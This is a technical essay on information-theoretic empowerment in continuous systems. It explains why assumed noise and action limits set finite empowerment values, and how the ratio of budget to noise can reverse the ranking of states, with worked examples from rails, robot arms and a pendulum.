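# How assumed noise and action limits set the scale of empowerment in continuous systems

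## Empowerment and channel capacity

Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence what it later senses. An agent is anything that can act and sense the results, such as an animal, a robot or a simulated creature. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment* (2005), using information theory. They treated the agent's surroundings as a communication channel, with actions as input and sensor readings as output, and defined empowerment as the most information the channel can carry. In a world with a finite list of possible readings, the amount depends only on how that world works. In a continuous world, where a position or a speed can take any value, the amount is infinite unless we assume some noise and some limit on the actions, so every finite value depends on those assumptions.

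The idea of empowerment came partly from board games such as Othello, where good players try to maintain their mobility, the number of moves open to them, because a player with more moves is on average better off. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a similar quantity for any agent. They could not simply count actions, since several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. They also excluded any influence that the agent cannot perceive. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives the effect, even indirectly, that control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can observe it.

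### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Suppose a small robot in a corridor of square cells has four commands: left, right, forward and wait. A wall blocks the way forward, so "forward" and "wait" both leave the robot where it is. After each command its sensor reports the cell it stands in, so the four commands produce only three possible readings.

Entropy is the uncertainty about a random quantity before anyone observes it. For a quantity X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is

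H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the unit is the bit. If the robot picks its four commands equally often, the reading is "left cell" a quarter of the time, "right cell" a quarter of the time and "same cell" half the time, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. Conditional entropy, H(S′|A), is the uncertainty about the reading S′ that remains on average once one knows the command A. Here nothing remains, because each command has one certain result. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

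I(A;S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A).

It is the amount that the reading reveals, on average, about the command, and in this case it is again 1.5 bits.

That figure depends partly on the robot choosing its commands equally often. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the maximum mutual information over all input distributions. If the robot goes left a third of the time, goes right a third of the time and splits the remaining third between "forward" and "wait", the three readings are equally likely. The mutual information then rises to its maximum of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits.

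Suppose the wheels slip, so that a command to go left or right fails half the time and the robot stays put. The best mix is the same as before. The entropy of the reading is now 1.252 bits, but 0.667 bits of uncertainty remain even for someone who knows the command, so the capacity is 0.585 bits. This is exactly one bit less than without slipping, although the robot can still reach all the same cells. Noise lowers capacity by making the outcomes of different actions overlap.

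### The definition

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions to the sensor reading that follows the last of them. With A for the whole sequence, S′ for the later reading and s for the state from which the agent starts,

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A;S′ | s).

Empowerment is zero when nothing the agent does affects what it senses. The first paper gave the formula without a fixed starting state. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper from the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv computed a separate value for each position in a maze. Most later work does the same, because comparing states requires a value for each one.

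The distribution p(a) is used to find the capacity, not to describe how the agent behaves, and an agent in a highly empowered state may do nothing at all. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) and *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) therefore distinguish potential empowerment, which is the maximum, from effective empowerment, which is the information that one particular way of acting carries. The original definition is open-loop, meaning the agent fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance and does not react to what it senses along the way. Both papers use closed-loop versions, in which the inputs to the channel are policies that can react. *Active Inference* (2026) also distinguishes objective empowerment, calculated from the true behaviour of the environment, from subjective empowerment, calculated from what the agent believes about it.

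### Counting outcomes in a discrete world

When every action sequence has one certain result, H(S′|A) is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the reading. Entropy is largest when all the possible readings are equally likely, and an agent that is free to choose its actions can always make them so. In their survey *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive the general result that empowerment in a deterministic discrete world is the logarithm of the number of distinct readings the agent can bring about. Eight readings therefore give log₂ 8 = 3 bits, without any need to assume noise.

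On an open grid, an agent that can step to any of four neighbouring cells or stay put can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. Its empowerment is therefore 2.32 bits for one step (5 cells) and 5.93 bits for five steps (61 cells). Walls lower empowerment by reducing the number of reachable cells. In the ten-by-ten maze of Klyubin and colleagues, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) in the most cramped cell to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells) in the best one.

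The number of distinct outcomes depends on the sensor as well as on the world. In another of their experiments, the agent could push a box around the open grid. With a sensor that reported only the agent's own position, five-step empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. With a sensor that also reported the box's position, it rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because two paths to the same cell might leave the box in different places. The agent could do no more than before, but the new sensor distinguished outcomes that the first one could not. In a discrete model, the list of possible sensor readings determines which outcomes count as different, but a continuous model has no such list.

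### Differential entropy

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, treated continuous signals in the third part of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). One can reach most of the continuous theory, he wrote, by cutting the continuum into many small regions, doing the discrete calculation and letting the regions shrink. Entropy itself does not come through this intact, since it grows without end as the regions become smaller and more numerous. The usual substitute is differential entropy, which replaces the sum with an integral over the probability density:

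h(X) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx.

Differential entropy can be negative and depends on the unit of length, which is odd for a measure of uncertainty. If a position is equally likely to lie anywhere on a rail one metre long, its differential entropy is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. On a half-metre rail it is −1 bit. If the same rails are measured in centimetres, the values are 6.64 and 5.64 bits. Shannon wrote that in the continuous case the measurement is "relative to the coordinate system" (quoted in Ellerman, 2020, *Extending Shannon entropy to continuous variables*).

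The entropies of the two rails differ by one bit in either unit, and mutual information is also a difference between entropies. Suppose that a robot on the one-metre rail has four commands, each of which sends it to a different quarter of the rail, where it is equally likely to end up at any point. If it uses the commands equally often, its final position is uncertain over a metre before one knows the command and over 25 centimetres afterwards. The mutual information is 0 − (−2) = 2 bits in metres and 6.64 − 4.64 = 2 bits in centimetres. Changing the unit adds log₂ 100 to both terms, so it cancels, as long as the change applies to the whole reading, noise included. The counting rule also gives two bits for four outcomes, and four commands could not carry more even if each sent the robot to an exact point. If the robot could instead choose any point on the rail with equal chance and always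 land exactly there, the first term would still be 0 bits in metres, but the second would be minus infinity and the information infinite.

### The linear Gaussian channel

For continuous channels in general, the survey by Salge and colleagues reported in 2013, there was no known formula for the capacity. Most of the exact reasoning about continuous empowerment therefore uses a special case for which engineers had long had one. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012), in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, write it as

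S = TA + Z.

For a robot arm, A is the list of motor commands for each joint at each time step. S is the list of sensor readings at the end, such as the position and speed of the hand. T is a matrix in which each entry is the amount that one unit of one command changes one of the readings. Z is the random part of the readings, which the commands do not affect. It follows a Gaussian distribution, and Salge and colleagues suggest sensor inaccuracy as one possible reason for it. The model also needs a limit on the actions, because large enough commands would make any noise negligible. The usual choice is a power budget P, an upper limit on the average squared size of the actions. The name comes from radio engineering, and P need not be physical power.

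Few machines are linear, so the model is an approximation around one starting state. It describes small departures from the path the machine would follow without commands. An arm that is nearly stretched out responds differently from a folded one, so T differs between them. If Z and P are the same in every state, all differences in empowerment between states come from T.

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) still use this model in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. They linearise the dynamics around the path the system follows without commands, take the actions to be Gaussian under a power budget, and add noise to the sensor reading because real sensors are noisy and the capacity has to be finite. In one experiment, the horizon is 1.3 seconds in steps of 0.01 seconds, so A is a sequence of 130 torques.

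### The pendulum

That experiment used two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon. A single pendulum, a weight on a rigid rod that can swing all the way round, has been the standard test of continuous empowerment since the 2012 paper. Its state consists of the angle φ, measured from the upright position, and the angular velocity. The action is a push that adds to the angular acceleration during one time step. Gravity also adds (g/l) sin φ to the angular acceleration, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the length of the rod.

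The system is small enough to write T out in full. For three successive pushes, each lasting a time Δt, Salge and colleagues obtain the following effects per unit of push:

| | First push | Second push | Third push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final angle | 2Δt² | Δt² | 0 |
| Final angular velocity | Δt (1 + Δt² (g/l) cos φ₂) | Δt | Δt |

Here φ₂ is the angle the pendulum would reach after two steps with no push. One entry is zero because the third push changes the velocity but has no time to change the angle. Of the six entries, only the effect of the first push on the final velocity depends on where the pendulum starts. The cosine in that entry is positive near the top, where gravity enlarges any early displacement, and negative near the bottom, where gravity pulls the weight back. With fewer than three steps, that entry would not depend on the state, and all states would have equal empowerment.

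### Why the ranking of states matters

People compute empowerment mainly to make a machine behave sensibly without giving it a goal. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, did this with a pole hinged to a cart, which a controller could push with a force of 10 newtons in either direction. At each step the controller worked out the state each push would lead to, computed the empowerment of both states and chose the push that led to the higher one. It balanced the pole without being instructed to. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, used empowerment to make an agent rebuild a world of blocks around itself. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) uses it as a measure of preparedness to train a policy in advance, on the reasoning that options are worth having even before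 there is a use for them.

Other researchers want a formal measure of an agent's options for its own sake. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies a closed-loop version of empowerment to a human who shares an environment with a robot. It expresses empowerment in bits per time window to compare it with the entropy of the human's possible goals, and this comparison is only valid if the absolute value of empowerment is meaningful.

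When each push leads to one known state, only the order of the values affects a controller's choice. Shah and colleagues use natural logarithms where the Hertfordshire papers use base 2, which multiplies every value by 0.69 but changes no decision. In one of the 2012 pendulum maps, the values ran only from 0.20 to 0.33 bits, well below the one bit that a clean choice between two outcomes would give, and the controller still swung the pendulum up and brought it to rest at the top. Large values give no guidance if they are all equal. According to the survey, an agent with a horizon of 100 steps could reach every cell in the ten-by-ten maze from every other, so all the cells would score log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the agent would have no reason to prefer any of them. A new noise model that doubled every value on the pendulum's map would not change its motion, but one that raised the value of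 the hanging position above those of its neighbours could leave the pendulum hanging.

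## Why a noiseless continuous system has infinite empowerment, and what makes it finite

A robot has infinite empowerment if it can stop at any point on a one-metre rail and its sensor reports that point exactly. Salge and colleagues prove this in their survey with the channel s = a, in which the sensor reading equals the action and the action can be any number between 0 and 1.

If the robot chooses every stopping point with equal chance, h(S) is 0 bits in metres, as before. To find h(S|A), suppose first that the robot's aim were slightly off, so that it stopped anywhere within an interval of width w around the chosen point. Then h(S|A) would be log₂ w. That is −6.64 bits for a width of one centimetre, −9.97 bits for a millimetre and −19.93 bits for a micrometre. Every halving of w subtracts another bit, and for an exact robot w is zero. Hence h(S|A) = −∞, and

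I(A;S) = h(S) − h(S|A) = 0 − (−∞) = ∞.

No other way of choosing actions can exceed this, so the capacity is infinite too.

The infinity can also be proved without differential entropy, so it is not an artifact of that quantity. If the rail is divided into n equal segments and the robot picks one at random, the reading identifies the segment, which gives log₂ n bits. The exact position carries at least as much information as the segment number, because the position determines the segment. So the mutual information is at least log₂ n for every n. A thousand segments give about 10 bits, a million give about 20, and nothing in the model limits n.

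*The Geometry of Empowerment* uses this argument for an agent that someone observes at a random time. With probability 1 − γ the agent is still at its starting point and the observation reveals nothing, so the bound becomes γ log₂ n, which also grows without limit. The length of the rail doesn't matter in either version, so even a rail one micrometre long would have infinite capacity. The paper points out that such empowerment may be worth little. If all reachable states lie within a distance ε of one point, and the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the expected rewards of the best and worst choices differ by at most 2ε.

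Some noiseless systems have finite empowerment. If every command sends the robot to one of three fixed stops, the counting rule gives log₂ 3 bits, and if no command has any effect, empowerment is zero. In most machines, however, a slightly different push leads to a slightly different position, so every state has infinite empowerment. In *C-STEP*, a paper on safe robot navigation, Daubt and Redder (2026) conclude that the original definition cannot measure an agent's local influence in such a system. That definition would give a robot wedged between two walls, with a millimetre of room to move, the same value as a robot in an open hall.

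Even if some readings are noisy, empowerment is infinite when the actions affect any combination of readings that has no noise, because the agent could send all its information through that combination. Salge and colleagues therefore allow noiseless dimensions only where the actions have no effect.

### Zero noise and unlimited actions

The capacity can also become infinite with fixed noise if the actions have no limit. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, derives both cases from the channel S = A + Z, where the action A and the noise Z are Gaussian. The mutual information is the uncertainty about A before observing S minus the uncertainty afterward, and it diverges in both cases. As the noise variance falls to zero, the uncertainty after observing S falls to minus infinity. As the action variance grows without limit, the uncertainty before observing S grows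 to infinity.

A robot on an endless rail is an example of unlimited actions. Suppose the noise on its position has a standard deviation of one centimetre, and the robot uses only stopping points ten centimetres apart. Fewer than one reading in a million then falls closer to a wrong point than to the right one. With 1,024 stopping points, on about 100 metres of rail, the robot can convey almost exactly 10 bits. With a million points, on 100 kilometres of rail, it can convey almost 20. Stronger noise would not stop this growth, because the robot could space the points further apart.

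Empowerment is therefore finite only if we assume both noise and a limit on the actions. Either assumption alone leaves it infinite, as the micrometre rail shows for limited actions without noise. Belikov suggests assuming noise on the observations or the actions, and bounding the range or the covariance of the actions. The bound also matters when a programmer trains a policy with this mutual information as its reward, because without a bound, training will favour ever larger actions.

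The assumption of noise is easier to justify physically than the assumption of a power budget. Every real sensor and motor has some noise, which an engineer could in principle measure, so only the noiseless model has infinite empowerment. Real motors have limits too, but not necessarily in the form of a power budget. The survey uses a power budget because it makes the problem tractable, and suggests that other limits, such as a peak limit, would probably suit a real robot better.

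### Why a simulation returns a finite number

A simulation of a noiseless system returns a finite empowerment because computers store real numbers with finite precision. The program tries a finite list of action sequences. In a deterministic continuous system, different sequences almost always end in states that differ in some decimal place. If the program counts any difference as a distinct outcome, every sequence has its own outcome, and the counting rule gives the logarithm of the number of sequences, which the survey calls meaningless.

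A simulated pendulum with five possible pushes at each of three steps has 5³ = 125 possible action sequences, so its empowerment is log₂ 125, or 6.97 bits, whether it is hanging, standing upright or spinning. If the programmer allows ten pushes instead of five, the empowerment rises to 9.97 bits in every state, because it depends on the programmer's list of pushes and not on the pendulum.

A longer list would raise the value until it reached the limit of the number format. A 64-bit number can carry at most 64 bits, so a reading of angle and velocity can carry at most 128. Even a complete count would mostly reflect the number format. Neighbouring floating-point numbers in the standard 64-bit format are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart near 1 and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ apart near 0.001. The count would therefore include many more distinct positions near the coordinate's zero, wherever the programmer had put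 it.

Researchers who study neural networks ran into the same problem when they tried to measure the mutual information between a network's input and the output of each layer. Several groups estimated it by sorting each neuron's output into bins. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proved that in deterministic networks with common activation functions, such as the sigmoid, this mutual information is infinite for continuous inputs. For inputs from a finite dataset, it is a constant that does not depend on the network's parameters. Any change in the estimates during training must therefore have come from the binning.

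*Information Bottleneck* (2021) identifies that constant as the logarithm of the number of inputs in the dataset, since with exact arithmetic each input produces its own pattern of activity. Its solution is to study low-precision networks, in which each neuron has only a few possible output levels. Because the rounding is part of the network rather than added by the analyst, one can compute the information exactly. Similarly, a robot whose sensor reports only whole centimetres has a finite list of readings, so the discrete theory applies without any assumption about noise.

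### The capacity of a single Gaussian channel

The linear Gaussian channel, S = TA + Z, models a sensor with a continuous reading S, where A is the action and Z is Gaussian noise with variance N. With one action and one reading, T is a single number t, and the gain is g = t². The action has a power budget P.

For someone who knows the action, only the noise is uncertain. A Gaussian with variance N has a differential entropy of ½ log₂(2πeN), so this is h(S|A). To find the largest possible h(S), note that the variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of the reading is at most gP + N. Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, and Gaussian actions produce Gaussian readings. The largest h(S) is therefore ½ log₂(2πe(gP + N)). In the difference the factor 2πe cancels, which leaves

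C = ½ log₂(1 + gP/N).

Salge and colleagues apply this formula to several parallel channels, using water-filling to divide the budget among them. In both their 2012 paper and the survey, the formula contains the singular value t, but the derivation gives t².

Capacity depends on the gain g, the budget P and the noise variance N only through the signal-to-noise ratio gP/N. Suppose one unit of command moves a robot's hand by 2 centimetres, so g = 4. With P = 25 and a noise variance of 1 square centimetre, the ratio is 100 and the capacity is ½ log₂ 101, or 3.33 bits. If a better sensor halves the standard deviation of the noise, N falls to a quarter, the ratio rises to 400 and the capacity rises to 4.32 bits. Doubling the amplitude of the actions has the same effect, because it multiplies P by four. So does a longer lever that moves the hand twice as far per unit of command. Someone who knows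 only that the capacity is 4.32 bits therefore cannot tell whether the robot has become stronger or the modeller has assumed a quieter sensor.

This equivalence holds in the linear model. Large actions can take a real machine outside the region where T describes it, but lowering the noise cannot. The survey therefore calls for a budget that keeps actions small enough for the linear approximation to hold.

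The effect of changing the ratio also depends on its current size. At a ratio of 100, halving the noise standard deviation adds almost a full bit. At a ratio of 0.01, it nearly quadruples the capacity, but only from 0.007 to 0.028 bits. The capacity goes to infinity as N goes to zero or P to infinity, but for large ratios the growth is only logarithmic, and reducing the noise standard deviation a thousandfold adds about 10 bits. A modeller who picks a very small noise value to imitate a noiseless system therefore gets a modest number that may look like a property of the machine.

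### The number of distinguishable outcomes

In a deterministic discrete world, 2^C is the number of possible outcomes. For noisy channels, people often read it as an effective number of outcomes that the agent can bring about and tell apart. For the Gaussian channel, 2^C is √(1 + gP/N). When gP/N is large, this is close to the standard deviation that the actions produce in the reading, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The robot hand with 3.33 bits has about ten distinguishable outcomes because its actions spread the hand over a range ten times as wide as the noise.

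The curves of two Gaussian distributions always overlap, so no two outcomes are perfectly distinguishable and this number is not an exact count. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* notes that capacity describes coding over many repeated uses of a channel, and that it becomes an error-free count only in deterministic environments. If the robot combined k hand movements into one long message, it could choose among roughly 10^k messages, and a receiver could identify the right one with an error rate that falls towards zero as k grows. If the robot moves its hand only once, to one of ten places, it cannot be certain that the sensor will distinguish that place from the other nine.

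### Bounded actions and small noise

If the actions have hard limits, the reachable set, which contains all the outcomes that the allowed actions can produce, has a finite size. When the noise is small compared with that size, a simple formula gives the capacity. Weak noise hardly blurs the readings, so h(S) is close to the entropy of the outcomes without noise. In a bounded set, entropy is largest when all points are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of the set's volume V (its length in one dimension and its area in two). The noise has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πeN) in each dimension. If the agent can control m dimensions, each with independent noise of variance N, then

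C ≈ log₂ V − (m/2) log₂(2πeN).

Daubt and Redder derive the one-dimensional version for empowerment. They write it as an equality, but it is exact only in the limit of vanishing noise. *First- and Second-Moment Constrained Gaussian Channels* (2021) proves this limit for one-dimensional communication channels with bounded inputs, showing that the difference between the true capacity and the formula goes to zero as the input range grows relative to the noise. *On the Capacity of MIMO Optical Wireless Channels* (2019) proves the same in several dimensions, for light sources with a maximum intensity.

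Suppose a robot can reach any point on a rail 10 units long and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so N = 0.01. The formula gives 3.32 + 1.27, or about 4.60 bits. Published bounds put the exact capacity between 4.60 bits (*The Capacity of Fading Vector Gaussian Channels Under Amplitude Constraints*, 2022) and 4.66 bits (*Upper and Lower Bounds on the Capacity of Amplitude-Constrained MIMO Channels*, 2017).

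A capacity of 4.60 bits corresponds to 24.2 outcomes on 10 units of rail, or one outcome every 0.41 units. In general, this spacing, which is the effective resolution of the measure, is √(2πe), or 4.13, times the standard deviation of the noise. In m dimensions, the formula amounts to dividing the reachable set into cells 4.13 standard deviations on each side and taking the logarithm of their number. The resolution is an average, not a sharp threshold. If the robot used stopping points exactly 0.41 units apart, a reading from the middle of the rail would fall closer to a wrong point about 4% of the time, and points closer together than this still add a little information.

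The table lists the values for the rail and for a 10-by-10-unit tabletop where a robot can reach every point.

| Noise standard deviation | Effective resolution | Rail (m = 1) | Table (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 3.60 bits | 7.19 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 4.60 bits | 9.19 bits |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 5.60 bits | 11.19 bits |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 11.24 bits | 22.48 bits |

Each halving of the noise standard deviation adds one bit of empowerment per controllable dimension. If every state has the same number of controllable dimensions, all states gain the same number of bits and their ranking does not change. Daubt and Redder rely on this when they drop the noise term and rank states by the volume of the reachable set.

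### Fisher information and the Jeffreys prior

The formula assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere. A more general version allows it to vary and uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the readings change when the action changes slightly. If the noise is Gaussian with a fixed variance, the square root of the Fisher information is the distance that the outcome moves per unit of action, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Adding this up over all the allowed actions gives the length of the reachable set in the same unit, which physicists call its Fisher length, L. For the rail, L is 10/0.1 = 100. *Capacity Analysis of Molecular Communications with Ratio Shift Keying Modulation* (2022), a study of signalling with molecules, gives the resulting capacity, which in this notation is

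C ≈ log₂(L/√(2πe)).

For the rail, this is again 4.60 bits. The distribution of actions that achieves this limit is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. It gives more probability to actions where a small change has the most effect on the reading. Statisticians call it the Jeffreys prior and use it to assume as little as possible about an unknown quantity. *Optimizing information transmission in optogenetic Wnt signaling* (2025) derives the same result for a signalling pathway in cells, and notes that the small-noise approximation is common in studies of biological systems.

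Abbott and Machta (2017), in *A Scaling Law From Discrete to Continuous Solutions of Channel Capacity Problems*, apply the idea to a channel without Gaussian noise. If an agent can set a coin's bias anywhere from "always tails" to "always heads", and its sensor counts the heads in 100 flips, the Fisher length is π√100, or about 31.4. This gives about 2.9 bits, or between seven and eight distinguishable settings. The sensor has 101 possible readings, but chance variation in the count makes most neighbouring readings useless for telling settings apart.

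The coin example also shows that the noise level depends on how much data the sensor collects. With 400 flips, the Fisher length would double and the capacity would rise by one bit. *From Bayesian Asymptotics to General Large-Scale MIMO Capacity* (2025) finds the same pattern in radio receivers, where quadrupling a large number of antennas adds one bit per dimension. Averaging four independent readings of a robot's position halves the noise, so even with a real sensor, the modeller has to decide how long a reading lasts.

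### When the small-noise formula fails

The formula assumes that the agent can spread its outcomes evenly over the reachable set. An additional limit on average power can prevent this and lower the capacity. In the one-dimensional theorem, with inputs between 0 and A, such limits have no effect as long as they allow a mean of A/2 and a mean square of A²/3, the values for a uniform distribution.

The formula also requires the noise to be small compared with the reachable set. For a rail 0.1 units long and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, it gives −2.05 bits, but capacity is never negative. *Information capacity in the weak-signal approximation* (2010) covers the case where the noise is large compared with the signal. The best strategy is then to use only the two most extreme actions, so the capacity cannot exceed one bit. For the short rail, it is about 0.16 bits.

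In several dimensions, the reachable set must be large compared with the noise in every direction, and a large total volume is not enough. For a strip 10 units long and 0.01 units wide, again with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the formula with m = 2 gives −0.77 bits, although the agent could obtain 4.60 bits from the length alone. The noise hides the width almost completely, so m should be 1.

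Abbott and Machta describe how directions start to matter as the noise falls, the longest first and the shorter ones later. If the noise standard deviation on the strip were 0.0001, the width would span 100 standard deviations, and the formula with m = 2 would correctly give 19.2 bits. The number of dimensions an agent can control thus depends partly on the assumed noise. Halving the noise adds about one bit to the empowerment of an agent on the strip when the standard deviation is 0.1, and two bits when it is 0.0001.

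## How the ratio of action power to noise reverses the ranking of states

An agent may be able to move outcomes far in one direction from one state, and a moderate distance in two directions from another. Which state has more empowerment depends on the noise, because strong noise can completely hide the shorter movements, as it hid the width of the strip. With several actions and several readings, the same linear Gaussian channel, S = TA + Z, shows exactly when the ranking of the two states changes.

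### Splitting the channel into directions

Suppose two motors slide a robot's hand across a table, and a sensor reports the hand's two coordinates. In state B, each motor moves the hand along its own axis, by one unit per unit of command. In state A, the arm is in a position where either motor moves the hand diagonally, adding one unit to both coordinates:

T_A = [1 1; 1 1], T_B = [1 0; 0 1].

In state A, the hand's movement depends only on the sum of the two commands. If the robot gives both motors a command of 0.707, so that the squared commands add up to 1, each coordinate changes by 1.41 and the hand moves 2 units along the diagonal. If it gives them equal and opposite commands, the hand stays still. In state B, any pair of commands whose squares add up to 1 moves the hand 1 unit.

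The singular value decomposition finds such directions for any matrix. It factors T into UΣVᵀ, a rotation followed by a stretch along each axis and then another rotation. The stretch factors are the singular values, and their squares are the gains. State A has singular values 2 and 0, so its gains are 4 and 0, while state B has gains 1 and 1.

If the noise is independent and has the same variance N in every reading, rotating the readings does not change it. The channel then separates into single channels that do not interfere with each other, one for each direction. Telatar (1999), in *Capacity of multi-antenna Gaussian channels*, used this method for radio links with several antennas, and his first two examples include the matrices of states A and B. Salge and colleagues brought it to empowerment, with the noise variance set to 1 by a choice of units. The capacity is the sum of the single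 capacities,

C = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢPᵢ/N),

where the maximum is over all ways of dividing the budget P into parts Pᵢ.

### Water-filling

A little extra power in direction i raises the capacity at a rate proportional to 1/(N/gᵢ + Pᵢ). The best place for the next bit of power is therefore wherever N/gᵢ + Pᵢ is smallest. Engineers picture a vessel with an uneven floor, whose height under direction i is N/gᵢ, and pour in an amount P of water. The deepest part, which belongs to the largest gain, fills first. When the water has settled at a level μ, the depth above each part of the floor is the power for that direction:

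Pᵢ = μ − N/gᵢ, or zero where the floor is higher than μ.

With gains of 4 and 1 and a noise variance of 1, the floor heights are 0.25 and 1. The strong direction gets the whole power budget until P reaches 0.75, and above that the weak direction gets some too. With P = 2, the water level is 1.625, the strong direction gets 1.375 and the weak one 0.625, and the capacity is 1.70 bits. An equal split would give 1.66 bits, and putting all the power into the strong direction would give 1.58.

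When P/N is very small, only the deepest part of the vessel holds any water, and the capacity is approximately

C ≈ g_max P/(2N ln 2).

The other gains make no difference. When P/N is very large, the floor is shallow compared with the water and the k directions with non-zero gains get almost equal shares:

C ≈ (k/2) log₂(P/(kN)) + ½ log₂(g₁g₂…g_k).

The number of controllable directions now matters most, because each fourfold increase in P/N adds one bit per direction. States with the same number of directions are ranked by the product of their gains. *MIMO I*, a chapter of a textbook on wireless communication, derives both limits. For two readings, the square root of the product of the gains is proportional to the area over which a given budget can spread the outcomes, so ranking by this product is another form of the volume rule for small noise.

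### Two states that change places

For states A and B, the division of the budget is simple. State A has only one useful direction, which gets everything, and state B has two equal ones, which get half each. Hence

C_A = ½ log₂(1 + 4P/N) and C_B = log₂(1 + P/(2N)).

The two are equal when 1 + 4P/N = (1 + P/(2N))², which gives P/N = 12.

| P/N | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 bits | 0.58 bits |
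| 4 | 2.04 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 12 | 2.81 bits | 2.81 bits |
| 24 | 3.30 bits | 3.70 bits |
| 100 | 4.32 bits | 5.67 bits |

With unit noise, the ranking reverses when the budget rises above 12. If we instead fix the budget at 1 and reduce the noise, the ranking reverses when the variance falls below 1/12, a standard deviation of 0.29 units. At a variance of 1/24, the values are again 3.30 and 3.70 bits. The robot and its motors are the same, so whether a controller that seeks empowerment would go to state A or state B depends only on the sensor precision the modeller assumed.

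Beyond the crossing, the gap keeps growing because each halving of the noise standard deviation eventually adds two bits in state B but only one in state A.

With two directions, the top gain and the product of the gains determine whether the ranking of two states can reverse. If one state has the larger top gain and the other has the larger product, the first scores higher at low P/N and the second at high P/N, so the ranking reverses at some ratio in between. If the same state has both, it scores higher at every ratio, because even the division of the budget that is best for the other state yields at least as much information in this one.

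### The missing square

Telatar writes λ for the square of a singular value and √λ for the singular value itself, and the capacity formula in *MIMO I* also has the square. Salge and colleagues leave out the square, and it is also missing from the formulas in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) and *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023).

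Squaring preserves the order of the largest singular values and the order of their products, so with two directions the test for a reversal gives the same result with or without the square. But without the square, states A and B would swap ranks at P/N = 4 instead of 12.

### The pendulum study

Salge and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in 2012, which they called inversion, while testing their method on the pendulum. They used four successive pushes. Apart from a common factor of Δt, which their printed matrix omits, the effects per unit of push are:

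| | First push | Second push | Third push | Fourth push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final angle | 3Δt + Δt³(g/l) cos φ₂ | 2Δt | Δt | 0 |
| Final angular velocity | 1 + Δt²(g/l)(cos φ₂ + 2 cos φ₃) | 1 + Δt²(g/l) cos φ₃ | 1 | 1 |

Here φ₂ and φ₃ are the angles the pendulum would reach after two and three steps with no push, and g in g/l is again the acceleration due to gravity. The matrix has two rows, so there are at most two gains.

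The simulated pendulum started at rest at the bottom and moved in steps of 0.01 seconds, with very slight damping. At each step, the controller considered several evenly spaced pushes, up to a maximum set by P. For each one, it predicted the pendulum's state after half a second of that push and computed the state's empowerment with the four-step matrix. It then applied the best push for a single step and repeated the calculation. The time step Δt in the matrix is separate from the simulation's 0.01 seconds and only affects how far ahead the empowerment calculation looks.

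In the successful runs, the motor was too weak to lift the weight directly. The controller pushed the pendulum one way until it stopped rising, then the other way, in growing swings. It braked shortly before the top, and the pendulum came to rest there. Empowerment sometimes fell along the way, because a moving pendulum cannot stay where it is. This helped the pendulum past local maxima where an agent in a maze would have stopped.

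The researchers repeated the run for 15 budgets and 15 time steps, both from 0.1 to 1.5. Depending on the combination, the pendulum came to rest upright, kept oscillating, or stayed at the bottom. At every budget, the pendulum came to rest upright with at least one time step, so the motor was always strong enough. The failures came from the map of empowerment values that the controller followed.

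Control was poor with both very short and very long time steps. As Δt shrinks, the terms that contain gravity become negligible, and the map approaches a simple wave in the angle. The top still has a high value, but the ridges that lead up to it disappear. In the worst case, the controller pushed the weight straight towards the top until gravity balanced the push, leaving it hanging at an angle. In other runs, the weight reached the top too fast and kept spinning. Longer steps produced ridges that guided both the approach and the braking. At Δt = 1.5, control worsened again and fine patterns appeared in the map, which the researchers attribute to the poor approximation.

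The true budget may also have changed across these comparisons. If the program used the matrix as printed, without the factor Δt, a nominal budget of P was equivalent to a true budget of P/Δt², which is 100 times P at Δt = 0.1 and less than half of P at Δt = 1.5.

The inversion appeared at Δt = 0.7. As the budget rose through 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5, a new ridge of high empowerment formed around the hanging position. At the higher budgets the pendulum stayed at the bottom, because the ridge was a local maximum and every nearby state had a lower value. According to the survey, the upright position kept a high value on all the maps. Salge and colleagues explain the inversion by water-filling.

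### What a range of 0.20 to 0.33 bits implies

On the map with values from 0.20 to 0.33 bits, the effective number of outcomes, 2^C, ranges only from 1.15 to 1.26. If one direction gets the whole budget, the actions produce between 32% and 58% as much variance as the noise. The effective resolution is therefore coarser than the spread of outcomes the agent can produce, and the map mainly shows where the pendulum responds most strongly to a push.

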